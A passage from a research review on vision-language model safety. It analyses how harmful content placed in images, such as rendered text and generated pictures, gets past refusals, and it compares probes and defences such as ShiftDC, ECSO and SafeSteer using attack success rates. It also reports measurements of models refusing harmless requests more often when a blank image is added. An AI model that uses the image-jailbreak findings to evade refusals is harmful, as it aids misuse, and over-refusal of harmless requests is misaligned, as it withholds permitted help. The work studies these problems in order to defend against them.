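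This classifier was trained on 3,024 harmful image-and-question pairs from two attack datasets and the 517 harmless pairs from MM-Vet v2. The results therefore show that layer 22 contains information that helps to recognise harmful requests with images, but not that a probe trained only on text could use it.

The accuracy figures also come from benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure false alarms. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. All the harmless training examples came from one benchmark of ordinary visual questions, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise the style of attack datasets.

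The results also do not establish that layer 22 is the best layer for images, because Verma and colleagues compared layers only for text, in Llama-3.3-70B. In that comparison, a classifier at the layer with the highest U-Score across languages averaged 73.4% on four toxicity datasets, while classifiers at three other layers averaged 59.1% to 68.3%.

### Signs of harm at the last token

Both of these measurements use image tokens, but most safety probes read the last token. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied the last token in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. They collected 100 pairs of harmless requests and 100 mixed pairs, each with one harmless and one harmful request. At each layer, they computed the average cosine similarity between the two requests' last-token activations for each type of pair. If the model represents harm, the activations should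 be less similar within mixed pairs than within harmless ones.

With text alone, the two averages began to diverge around layer 9, differed most near layer 20, and then drew closer. When the harmful requests contained a harmful picture, Li and colleagues found no clear divergence between the averages from layer 9 to layer 20. They concluded that the layers that detect harmful text stay inactive when the harm is in a picture.

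The average cosine may be too coarse a measure to show that the model fails to represent the harm in pictures. Suppose two activations are identical except that one has an extra component for harm, at right angles to the rest and a tenth as long. Their cosine is 0.995, so the component would barely show in an averaged curve, particularly if the pictures differed in many other ways. A linear probe along that component could still separate the two well if other inputs varied little in that direction. The result is still good evidence that harmful pictures have a smaller overall effect than harmful words at these layers.

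The two conditions also differ in wording. The harmful text requests name the harm, while the harmful image requests use inoffensive text, such as "How to make someone become this?" with a picture of an injured body. A matched comparison would replace the picture with a typed description of the injury.

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision also handles images differently from LLaVA. Its language model has 40 layers, eight of which use cross-attention to take in features directly from the vision encoder. No position in the text sequence represents part of the image, so the result cannot show when image tokens come to resemble text.

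Li and colleagues then learned two fixed additions to the input to make the model refuse harmful images without changing its weights. One is a pattern added to every image, and the other is a set of 300 vectors placed among the input tokens. Refusal of harmful image requests rose from 24.8% to 84.2% with the pattern and to 81.9% with the vectors. Refusal of harmless requests rose from 0.25% to 7.75% with the pattern and to 0.5% with the vectors.

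The additions moved the last-token activation further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and this difference grew over roughly layers 9 to 20, the same layers that responded to harmful text. Because the addition was the same for every request, the difference must come from the requests. Some information that separates harmful image requests from harmless ones is therefore available by those layers, at least once the addition is in place. Part of that information could come from wording. To discourage reliance on wording, the training data included harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. Without them, the model refused more than 90% of such harmless requests.

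### A later refusal signal with some images

Jiang and colleagues also read the last token, scoring how closely each layer's activation matches a set of refusal words. At each layer, they averaged this score separately over six unsafe and six safe examples, with a mix of text and images in each group, and subtracted the safe average from the unsafe one. The difference first exceeded its final-layer value at layer 16 and last did so at layer 29, so they chose that range from the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B.

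Attacks whose signal peaked later succeeded more often. Jiang and colleagues attribute the late peak in jailbreaks with generated images to an extra step in which the model turns the picture into something like text. However, the comparison covers only a few types of request, and this step cannot be the whole explanation because direct requests with matching images produce a strong signal. Indirect phrasing may also delay the peak because the model must combine the picture with the question to work out the request.

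Harmful words drawn in an image can affect a model's fairly early layers. Jiang and colleagues plotted FigStep requests against ordinary visual questions for the same model. The FigStep requests had begun to shift towards refusal by layer 10, and the two sets were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. The sets differ in style as well as harm, so part of the early shift may reflect style.

### The late-convergence hypothesis

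These results suggest that image content takes a text-like form only after the layers where text triggers refusal. This late-convergence hypothesis can explain lost refusals only if image tokens still differ from the equivalent text at those layers and this difference prevents the refusal. The rise in similarity with depth is evidence only about the first condition.

Some of the best evidence on where image and text processing match and where they differ comes from tasks unrelated to safety. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five kinds of question in matching text and image versions, such as counting objects in a list or in a picture. They identified the parts of the network that mattered for each version, then swapped those parts between versions. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the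 answer did little damage, but swapping the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent did a lot. The main difference between the formats was therefore in how the model processed the content itself.

The image tokens became similar to their text equivalents only in later layers, which Nikankin and colleagues considered too late to have much effect on the positions after them. To test this, they copied image-token activations from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the rest of the network could process the more text-like version sooner. On average, this closed a third of the accuracy gap between images and text, which is causal evidence that late convergence can reduce performance. Repeating the experiment with harmful images and checking whether refusals return would test the hypothesis directly.

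Two studies of image tokens in adapted models also found that the convergence occurs in late layers. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied the logit lens to image tokens and looked for the name of the object at each position. On average, the match was best at layer 25.7 of 33 in LLaVA and at layer 25.1 of 29 in a second model. Even at the best layer, only 6.5% of the second model's image tokens gave the correct object name.

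*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) trained an adapter to feed images to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b. It then analyzed the image tokens with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few features from a large set, in this case learned from text. These text features described the image tokens well only in the middle to late layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same pattern in Gemma but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, where image tokens never came to fit the text features on their own.

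### Images may resemble text from the start

All of these methods compare an image token with text at the same layer, with individual words, or with features learned from text. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared each image token with text from many layers. They ran about 3 million captions through each language model, stored the activations of words in context at eight depths, and looked up the stored activations nearest to each image token. GPT-5 then judged whether the matching words described that part of the picture. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens had at least one relevant match among the top five. The figure for the logit lens was 24%, and its results were especially poor in early layers. This suggests that part of the late peak in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* comes from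 its method.

Image tokens at the input were usually closest to text tokens from the middle layers, around 8 to 16. With Qwen2-7B and the SigLIP image encoder, image tokens from every layer were closest to text tokens from layer 16. The image tokens changed very little between layers. Text tokens in early layers represent words without much context, while the image encoder has already processed the whole picture before the language model receives the image tokens.

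On this account, the cosine similarity between image and text at the same layer rises because the text moves towards a form that the image tokens had from the start, while the image hardly changes. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. Image-token activations changed little from one layer to the next through the first ten layers, while text tokens changed sharply at layer 7.

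They also overwrote activations in the last three layers with those from layers 2 to 4. This changed the output very little at image positions and a great deal at text positions. But the text positions included the one where the model produces its answer, and changes made to image tokens this late have few layers left to affect the output. The small study's layer-by-layer measurements are therefore more informative.

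Krojer and colleagues' result is compatible with late convergence. A refusal mechanism at layer 9 may respond only to activations that look like layer-9 text, so an image token that resembles layer-16 text might not trigger it. They also did not test whether their matches affect the model's behaviour. But their result does show that image tokens can be meaningful before they resemble text at the same layer. Serra and colleagues found evidence for this in LLaVA too, where pictures of the same class had similar image-token activations at every depth, including layers where the cosine with text was still low. A probe trained on images might therefore work at an early layer where a text-trained one fails.

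A model can use an image even if its image and text tokens never converge. Chameleon keeps the two kinds of representation separate, yet it can answer questions about pictures because the token after the image passes the information on. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced a picture with random noise but kept the text-token activations from a run with the original picture. The model could still recover the right answer, so the text positions held enough of the image's content to answer the question. The similarity of image tokens to text is therefore only indirect evidence of what a last-token probe can read at a given layer.

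### How well the hypothesis explains lost refusals

Late convergence is consistent with both Xu and colleagues' finding of low similarity in the refusal layers and the absence of a clear divergence for images in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. But Li and colleagues' finding covers only layers 9 to 20. For the hypothesis to hold, harmful images must also separate from harmless ones in later layers, once their representations have become text-like. If they don't, the model may instead respond weakly to the harm at every layer.

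Refusal rates also vary more between models than a general delay would suggest. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that models refused between 10% and 93% of harmful natural images when the accompanying question was neutral. Late convergence could account for this only if its timing differed greatly between models, or if some models had learned to refuse images through another mechanism. The hypothesis also doesn't cover inputs without visual content, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that even a blank picture changes how readily models refuse.

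At most, the evidence indicates that in several adapted models, images are most similar to their text equivalents fairly late in the network, and that this lowers accuracy on some ordinary tasks. It is still uncertain whether this late similarity also prevents refusals. Li and colleagues' additions restored many refusals and acted in the same early-to-middle layers as harmful text, which suggests that image information can arrive in time but the model often fails to use it.

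### Why layer numbers do not line up

The table converts the main results to approximate shares of network depth.

| Source | Model (layers) | Tokens read | Measure | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (40) | last token | harmful vs. harmless text | 9–20 | 23–50% |
| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B (32) | last token | refusal words, text and images | 16–29 | 50–91% |
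| Krojer and colleagues | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP (28) | image tokens | layer of the closest text | 16 | 57% |
| Verma and colleagues | Molmo-7B (28) | average of all tokens | U-Score | 21–25 | 75–89% |
| *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* | LLaVA (33) | image tokens | object names | 25.7 | 78% |
| Serra and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (28) | image tokens and one text token | cosine similarity | last layers | near 100% |

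The table does not establish that a single model recognises harmful text in the first half of the network and that its image representations converge with text in the last quarter. The early figure comes from the last token of one model, while the late figures come from image tokens, or averages over all tokens, in others. In LLaVA-1.6, the refusal signal remains strong up to layer 29 of 32. If image and text representations also converged at about three quarters of the depth in that model, image content could still contribute to a refusal over several layers.

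Models also reach similar stages of processing at different depths. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision adds eight cross-attention layers to a 32-layer text model, which shifts the numbering, so its layer 20 corresponds to about layer 16 of the original. Expressing depth as a percentage of total layers corrects for a model's length but not for differences in training or in how images enter the network.

A layer number means little without the exact model version and the numbering convention. Verma and colleagues count 81 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 transformer layers, apparently because they include the input embedding. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for layers 25 to 35 of LLaVA-OneVision, but the version that Serra and colleagues studied has 28 layers.

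### Choosing a layer for a probe

The layer where a probe works best on text may not be the best layer for images. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, harmful and harmless text differ most near layer 20, so a developer with only text data might well choose that layer. But it is in the range where Li and colleagues saw no clear divergence for images.

The choice of layers can greatly affect detection. Jiang and colleagues tested their detector on harmful text drawn in images, with ordinary visual questions as the harmless examples. Its AUROC was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502, about chance, with only the layers they had left out. On MM-SafetyBench, which includes pictures of objects and scenes, the selected layers and the full set did almost equally well, at 0.977 and 0.960. These results concern a detector of refusal words, and a trained harmfulness probe might depend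 less on the layer.

Shortlisting layers with a high U-Score is reasonable when no labelled harmful images are available, since the score requires only ordinary images and captions. For a last-token probe, the score should be computed from last-token activations rather than averages over all tokens. It measures shared content in general, but a probe works across both formats only if harm lies along the same direction in each. A layer could represent dogs and cars similarly in images and text but represent harm differently.

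Probing a very late layer carries another risk. The closer a layer is to the output, the more its last-token activation may reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A monitor is most useful for harmful images that the model is about to answer, and a probe that relies on the refusal signal would miss those. An earlier layer may be better if a probe can already detect the harm there.

The most direct test is to train the text probe at every layer and measure its AUROC on a small set of harmful and harmless requests with images, at the token position where the probe will run. The test has to be repeated for each model. For example, when D'Incà and colleagues pushed activations along a refusal direction derived from text, refusal of unsafe images peaked at layer 31 in Gemma 3, 16 in Qwen3-VL and 19 in InternVL 3.5. The final score should come from separate examples, because the best of 30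 or 40 layers on a small set will have scored highest partly by chance.

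## A text-trained probe tested on requests with images

In February 2025, Zou and colleagues trained harmfulness probes on text at each layer of two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, then tested them on matching requests with images. They also trained new probes on the image versions. Together, these two experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a text probe transfers and why it fails.

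Four months earlier, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that the last-token activations of requests with images and of text-only requests form separate clusters. When the text stated the harm and the image was harmless, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely 61.53% of the time with the image and 1.91% without it. Their correction, CMRM, removes the shift that a meaningless image causes, and it cut the unsafe rate with the image to 3.15%. But separate clusters don't show which way adding an image moves a harmfulness score, or whether harmful and harmless requests remain distinguishable afterward.

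### How the matched requests were built

Zou and colleagues took 160 harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench, using only the eight of its 13 scenarios that involve clear-cut harm, such as fraud and physical harm. They left out topics such as legal advice, which text models also rarely refuse. Each instruction had three images: a generated picture, the harmful keywords drawn as text, and a combination of the two. The 160 harmless instructions came from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, a set of ordinary questions and tasks about images. Zou and colleagues made rendered-text and combined versions of these too, so each class had 480 inputs.

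The model under test wrote the captions for the text versions after being instructed to describe each image based on the request. If a caption reveals a harmful detail, the model must therefore have extracted that detail from the image in some form and been able to put it into words.

The probes read the last-token activation. Zou and colleagues trained them on 128 instructions from each class and held out the other 32.

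### Accuracy on text and on images

In the middle layers, the text probes classified about 90% of held-out text requests correctly. On requests with images, their accuracy fell to about 60%. The probes trained on images were only slightly more accurate, at about 65%.

If the only difference were an offset or a change of direction, the new probes should have recovered to about 90%. Their weak result suggests that the harm signal itself is weaker at the last token, or at least the part of it that a linear probe can read.

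The 65% figure is imprecise, though, because the held-out set has only 64 separate instructions. If the three versions of an instruction tend to get the same classification, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way, so the difference between 60% and 65% could be due to chance. The new probes also had to learn roughly 4,000 weights from 256 separate instructions. The text probes had the same number and did well, but a weaker signal is harder to find in a small sample.

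### Estimating the offset and the shrinkage

Zou and colleagues also report that the text probe classified about 95% of harmless requests with images and about 70% of harmful ones as safe. These two rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the failure is an offset and how much is shrinkage.

The estimate is not in their paper and needs some assumptions. Suppose that scores in every group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that the threshold is 0, and that the probe's 10% error rate on text is the same for both classes. The mean score of a group then follows from the share of the group below the threshold:

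mean score = −z(share classified as safe),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For harmless requests with images, z(0.95) is 1.64, so their mean is −1.64. For harmful ones, z(0.70) is 0.52, so their mean is −0.52.

| Estimated from the reported rates | Text with captions | Requests with images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmless | −1.28 | −1.64 |
| Mean score, harmful | +1.28 | −0.52 |
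| Separation between the means | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Midpoint between the means | 0 | −1.1 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0 | 90% | 62% |
| Best accuracy at any threshold | 90% | 71% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The separation between harmful and safe requests shrinks from about 2.6 to 1.1 standard deviations, and the midpoint between them shifts by about 1.1 standard deviations towards "safe". The shrinkage alone would have left accuracy at about 71%, and the offset alone at about 78%.

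With the threshold moved to −1.1, the probe would catch about 71% of harmful requests with images instead of 30%, but it would also flag about 29% of harmless ones instead of 5%. Few operators would accept that many false alarms on ordinary questions about photographs.

The published rates are rounded. If each is off by up to two percentage points, the separation could range from 0.9 to 1.4 and the offset from 1.0 to 1.2. The offset estimate also depends on image scores having the same spread as text scores, while the separation estimate only requires harmful and harmless image scores to have equal spread.

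The text probe with a better threshold should reach about 71% on images, yet the probes trained on images reached only 65%, even though training could in principle have found the text probe's direction. Rounding, sampling error or overfitting could each explain a difference of this size. Whatever the cause, a linear probe could probably do better than 65% on these activations.

### Why harmful requests move further

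Harmful requests are estimated to move 1.8 standard deviations towards "safe", and harmless ones only 0.4. If the image format added the same vector to every activation, both groups would move the same distance.

Much of the difference could come from removing harmful text rather than from adding images, as could also be true in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Replacing a caption with an image removes the alarming words from a harmful request, but a harmless request has no such words.

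*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It pairs the same unsafe image with two prompts that have the same intent, only one of which names the harm. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions had similar positions on an axis for general meaning but were clearly apart on an axis for refusal. Both versions included the image, so its presence can't explain the difference. However, this result is about refusal, and a harmfulness direction might behave differently.

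The choice of datasets is another problem, because all the harmful requests come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, so a probe may have learned to recognise the source. LLaVA had also been trained on the data that the harmless requests were drawn from, which could affect its activations on them. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) criticises earlier probing work in general for reporting accuracy without showing that the probe uses context rather than lower-level image properties.

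Such shortcuts would inflate the 90% on text. The probes trained on images could have used them too, which makes the 65% more surprising. A later experiment on the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, got a very different result. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on last-token activations to distinguish harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The probes were almost perfect in the middle and deep layers.

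Every harmful request in their probe data came with an image, but the text stated the harm, so their probes could succeed using the text alone. The result therefore doesn't show that LLaVA represents harm that appears only in a picture. They used about 10,000 inputs, while Zou and colleagues used fewer than 1,000, and they also took their harmless requests from a separate dataset. The comparison does show that adding an image doesn't in itself make harmful and harmless activations indistinguishable.

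Wei and colleagues object to the kind of data that Zou and colleagues used. They argue that when a harmful prompt is changed to "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" and paired with a picture, the new wording may cause the model to comply, regardless of the image's effect. They also argue that abstract harms such as fraud or invasion of privacy are hard to infer from a picture.

The point about wording applies only partly here, because Zou and colleagues used the same reworded prompt in both conditions. The caption differed, however, which brings back the problem of lost wording in another form. The objection about abstract harms is weaker, because if the pictures had not conveyed the harm, the model's captions would not have either, and the text probe should have done badly. Instead, the probe was right 90% of the time, although some of that accuracy may come from the difference between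 the datasets.

### The modality-induced shift and successful attacks

Zou and colleagues next asked whether the movement towards "safe" is related to lost refusals. From text alone, they computed a safety direction s, which is the difference-of-means harmfulness direction with its sign reversed. They measured the cosine between s and the modality-induced shift m for harmful requests. A higher cosine means that the shift points more directly towards "safe". The cosine was above 0.7 for requests that got a harmful answer and below 0.2 for those that the model refused.

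These values are large, since two random directions in a space with about 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. But m is an average over many requests, so the effects of particular pictures largely cancel out and leave what the requests have in common. The shift of a single request would usually have a lower cosine. A cosine of 0.7 also doesn't show how far the activations moved.

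The contrast between successful and failed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues sorted the requests by outcome before measuring the shift. The model begins its answer from the last-token activation, so that activation helps determine the outcome. Suppose images moved activations along s at random, with an average shift of zero, and the model answered every request that moved towards "safe" and refused the rest. The answered requests would then show a shift towards "safe" and the refused requests a shift away from it, even though images did not make requests look safer overall.

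The direction s adds to this problem. LLaVA refuses many harmful text requests, so s probably also contains a refusal component. Requests that the model answers will then, almost by definition, tend to lie further towards "answer" along s.

Zou and colleagues describe a clear positive correlation between the cosine and the attack success rate, based on four sets of requests. Two of the sets were sorted by whether the attack succeeded, so their success rates are necessarily 100% and 0%. The other two, the full set of harmful requests and a set that paired harmful text with a blank image, are more informative because they were not sorted by outcome.

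The blank-image set helps separate the effect of the format from that of the content. The harmful words remained in the input, yet the shift pointed partly towards "safe" and some attacks succeeded. This is evidence that part of the offset in these two models comes from the presence of an image. In other models, an image can shift activations the other way. D'Incà and colleagues report that the image-specific part of an activation may line up with the refusal direction whether or not the input is safe.

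### Correcting the score with a caption

Zou and colleagues turned their analysis into a correction called ShiftDC, which changes activations while the model runs and needs no training. For each request with an image, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a caption for the image.
2. It processes the prompt with the caption in place of the image, which gives an activation h_caption at each layer.
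3. It processes the original request, which gives h_image.
4. The method takes the difference m = h_image − h_caption, finds the part of it that lies along s, and subtracts that part:

h_corrected = h_image − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] s.

The rest of the shift, which is orthogonal to s, remains because it should contain the visual detail the model needs to answer.

Taking the dot product of both sides with s shows what the correction does:

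h_corrected · s = h_caption · s.

At the corrected layer, the request has exactly the same position along s as its caption version, so a difference-of-means probe would give the two the same score. ShiftDC can therefore correct both failures in the estimate above. Re-centring, which D'Incà and colleagues do with randomly coloured images, subtracts the same vector from every request, so it can remove an offset but cannot restore lost separation. ShiftDC restores the separation by giving each request the score of its caption version.

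After the correction, harmful and harmless requests with images separated clearly in a two-dimensional plot, and most harmful ones moved to the "unsafe" side of the text boundary. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works as intended, but the formula guarantees the position along s whatever caused the original shift, which limits what the result can show. Better evidence is that when the models were asked directly whether each request was harmful, the correction raised their accuracy on requests with images to about the same level as on text. The formula doesn't guarantee this improvement, although the information may still have come from the caption.

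The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B as unweighted averages over the eight scenarios with clear-cut harm. ECSO is an existing defence in which the model captions an image and then answers from the caption. Zou and colleagues applied it to every image, without its usual preliminary safety check.

| Where the harm appears | No defence | Caption replaces image (ECSO) | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
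| Typed question | 22.5% | – | – |
| Generated picture | 17.7% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Rendered text | 52.7% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Picture with rendered text | 53.3% | 18.8% | 10.3% |

Over all 13 scenarios, ShiftDC cut attack success on rendered text from 69.3% to 39.7%. This understates the improvement in eight of them, because in the five on politics and professional advice the model answered about 96% of requests without the correction and 88% with it. Zou and colleagues expected this, since a method that restores a text model's behaviour can't help with requests the text model doesn't refuse.

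Generated pictures were no more effective as attacks than typed questions in this test. Nearly all the increase in attack success came from rendered text. The probe experiment pooled the three kinds of image, so we can't tell from its 60% accuracy whether the text probe fails on pictures, on rendered text or on both.

Most of the safety gain also comes simply from having a caption. On rendered text, replacing the image with its caption achieves about nine tenths of ShiftDC's reduction. ShiftDC's clearer advantage is that the model still receives the image. On MM-Vet, LLaVA scored 30.5 without a defence, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with ECSO. False alarms on harmless requests rose by at most 1.6 percentage points in the four models tested.

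The correction increased the average response time on MM-SafetyBench from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds, mainly because the model has to write a caption first. ECSO took 0.65 seconds.

ShiftDC's results also depend on which layers it corrects. It worked best when it corrected the layers from the middle of the network to the end. Starting at the first layer gave the worst results, perhaps because harm has no clear linear direction that early. Correcting only the last ten layers also left attack success high. The example in Zou and colleagues' code corrects layers 10 to 31, using activations collected beforehand from uncorrected runs. A change at one layer carries forward to the next, so if each layer subtracts its full stored shift, activations in the later layers may end up further towards "unsafe" than those for the captions. This could help to explain why ShiftDC brought attack success below the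 rate for typed questions. But ECSO did so as well, so the captions themselves must be part of the reason.

### How well the correction holds up

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no keywords from a fixed list. Besides apologies, the list includes "However", "In fact", "illegal" and "important to note". A reply that gave full instructions for a crime and added that the crime was illegal would count as a refusal. Wei and colleagues found warnings of this kind in a substantial share of the harmful answers they examined. A correction that moves activations towards "unsafe" might add warnings without removing the instructions, and it would still be counted as successful under the keyword test.

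Wei and colleagues tested ShiftDC again on images paired with prompts that stated the harm, scoring responses by majority vote among a keyword list and two safety classifiers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with rendered text, ShiftDC lowered attack success from 79.6% to 42.2% on MM-SafetyBench, but only from 73.7% to 65.3% on HADES, another set of harmful requests. The safety direction came from MM-SafetyBench, which may explain why it worked better there. On ShareGPT4V-7B, however, attack success on HADES fell from 55.1% to 22.2%, so the direction can transfer between datasets in some models.

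In the retest, LLaVA's score on MME, a test of perception and reasoning, also fell by about 10% with ShiftDC, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured no loss. CMRM did much worse, barely changing attack success on HADES with rendered text (71.4%) and cutting the MME score by more than 60%. Liu and colleagues had reported only small changes in ability with CMRM on other tests. CMRM removes the whole shift, not just the part along a safety direction, so it may also remove useful visual information. Wei and colleagues had less reason to tune these methods because they were comparing them with their own, but the difference from the original results is large enough to matter.

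### Harmful images in newer models

LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are old models with weak safety training. In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined last-token activations in two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using 200 harmless requests from MM-Vet and 200 harmful ones from the illegal-activity scenario of MM-SafetyBench. The harmful requests came in four groups of 50: harmful text with a blank image, a generated picture, rendered text, and a picture with rendered text.

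In the final layer, harmful and harmless requests were clearly separated, unlike the mixed activations that Zou and colleagues saw in LLaVA. But requests with a harmful picture lay closer to the harmless cluster than requests with harmful text and a blank image did. Every request in this comparison included an image, so the presence of an image can't explain the difference. The harmfulness signal seems weaker when the harmful content is in the picture, which resembles shrinkage more than an offset.

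The evidence is a t-SNE plot of the activations after they were reduced to their principal components. t-SNE keeps neighbours together but can distort the distances between clusters, and Zeng and colleagues don't report the distances in the original space. The harmless requests again came from a different dataset, and the plot may partly show which requests the models were about to refuse, since signs of an imminent refusal are likely to be strong in the final layer.

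The models' behaviour on the benchmark's other scenarios agrees with the plot. The table gives their attack success rates without the new defence, as judged by the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3.

| Model | Harmful text, blank image | Generated picture | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.1% | 38.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.0% | 23.0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 2.0% |

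Attacks succeed much less often against the newer models. Rendered text was the most effective format against LLaVA, but it was less effective than pictures against both Qwen models. This may be because the newer models read text in images well enough to process it much like typed text, but still have to infer what is dangerous about a picture.

SafeSteer tries to close the remaining difference with a vector between the average activations for harmful pictures and harmful text. Leaving this vector out of the full defence raised the success rate of attacks with pictures from 1.0% to 5.1% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 2.2% to 3.1% in Qwen2.5-VL. However, the printed formula adds the vector from text to pictures, which would move a harmful picture's activation further from those of harmful text. Either the sign is a misprint or the vector works for a reason other than the one Zeng and colleagues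 give.

The problem can persist even when rates on MM-SafetyBench are low. Xiao and colleagues studied requests that become harmful only when the model combines an innocuous prompt with an image. In their pilot tests, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the harm, compared with 53.3% when the image did. In 37% of the 200 Qwen3-VL-8B failures they inspected, the reply seemed to overlook the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it addressed the risky item but raised no concern, as when the model identified a firearm and then explained how to swap its parts.

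They also show an example, involving self-harm, in which Qwen3-VL-8B with ShiftDC gave neither a refusal nor a warning. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, but the formula may explain why it does. ShiftDC gives a request the harmfulness score of its caption version. If the model doesn't detect the danger of combining the picture with the prompt, even from an accurate caption, both the caption version and the corrected request will score as safe.

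## Whether an image makes a request look safer or riskier

Zou and colleagues argue that an image moves a request's activations towards "safe", and in their tests even blank images had part of this effect. If this were true of VLMs in general, adding an image should make most of them refuse less. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tested this on 17 open models and found that a blank image made some refuse much less and others much more. Wei and colleagues had already disputed another part of the claim in March 2026, arguing that a model that complies with a harmful request has still recognised the harm.

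### Sensitivity and the refusal threshold

When a model starts refusing more harmful requests, it may have become better at telling harmful from harmless, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using both kinds of request. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

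threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z again converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A higher d′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

Adding a blank image made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more often but made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With text alone, it refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones, so d′ was 1.53 and c was −0.52. With the blank image, the rates rose to 96.8% and 74.1%, so d′ fell to 1.19 and the threshold moved by 0.73 towards refusal. Counting only the harmful requests would make the model look safer with the image, because that count can't distinguish a greater tendency to refuse from better discrimination.

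Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same measures to 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, affected the threshold more strongly and consistently than it affected sensitivity. So a request's context can change how often a model refuses without making it much better at recognising harm.

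The two measures resemble the offset and shrinkage of a probe's scores, but they describe refusals, not activations. Refusal rates alone also can't show whether an image made every request look more dangerous by the same amount or lowered the model's threshold for refusing, because H and F would rise identically in either case.

### Stricter and looser models

The blank-image study uses 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. All of them come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, and none mentions an image. The researchers sent each request alone and then with a plain white picture. They tested five of the models with reasoning both off and on, which gave 22 settings. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

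The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The table shows nine of them. Positive shifts mean more refusals, and the last column gives the effect of neutral text with as many tokens as the image.

| Model | Threshold shift | Change in d′ | Harmful requests refused, text → blank image | Harmless requests refused, text → blank image | Threshold shift, neutral text |
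|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | +0.02 | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | +0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | +0.48 | +0.14 | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.08 |
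| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | −0.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.09 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | −0.85 | −0.36 | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% | −0.73 |

In 14 settings, refusals of harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, and always in the same direction. The threshold moved more than d′ did in 16 of the 22 settings. Pixtral is an exception, because the image halved its refusals of harmful requests but barely affected its refusals of harmless ones, so its refusals also became less accurate.

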